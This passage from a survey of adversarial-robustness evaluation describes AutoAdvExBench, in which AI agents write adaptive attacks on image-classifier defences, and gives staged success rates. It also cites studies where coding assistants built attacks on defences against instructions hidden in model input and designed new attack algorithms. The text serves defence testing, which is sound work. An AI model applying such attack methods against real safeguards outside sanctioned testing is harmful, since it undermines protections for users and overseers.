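The methods do not cover ensembles that make random choices and, according to Jonas and Evans, do not scale beyond tiny models. They also tried an exact method, but it was slow even on networks with two or three layers. So for most defences in use, a report can give only the upper bound. Where a certificate exists, it also provides a check, because a successful attack on a certified image means there is an error in the attack, the proof or the code.

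### Adaptive attacks built by AI agents

An adaptive attack takes expert time, which is one reason designers often test their own defences poorly. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can do this work. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return altered versions within the usual budget. A program then measures the defence's accuracy on the altered images. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its clean value. Some defences may stay above that threshold under any attack, so a perfect score may be impossible.

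In the first version, from March 2025, the agent had to run the defence, obtain usable gradients, make FGSM work and then extend it to PGD. The best model on research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these four stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. Half of its 40 failures came before it had run the defence correctly on an image. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. The agent never found the right repair when gradients existed but pointed in useless directions.

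In the final version, published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Models have improved greatly since then, so current agents can probably break more.

Later work on language models supports this conclusion. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three recent defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, then wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised new attack algorithms, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods on language-model tests.

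Running an agent on a defence before publication costs little. In the March 2025 tests, it cost an average of between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The tester can easily verify a successful attack from the altered images, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence about the defence, at least until the tester has checked that the agent ran the defence correctly and obtained useful gradients.
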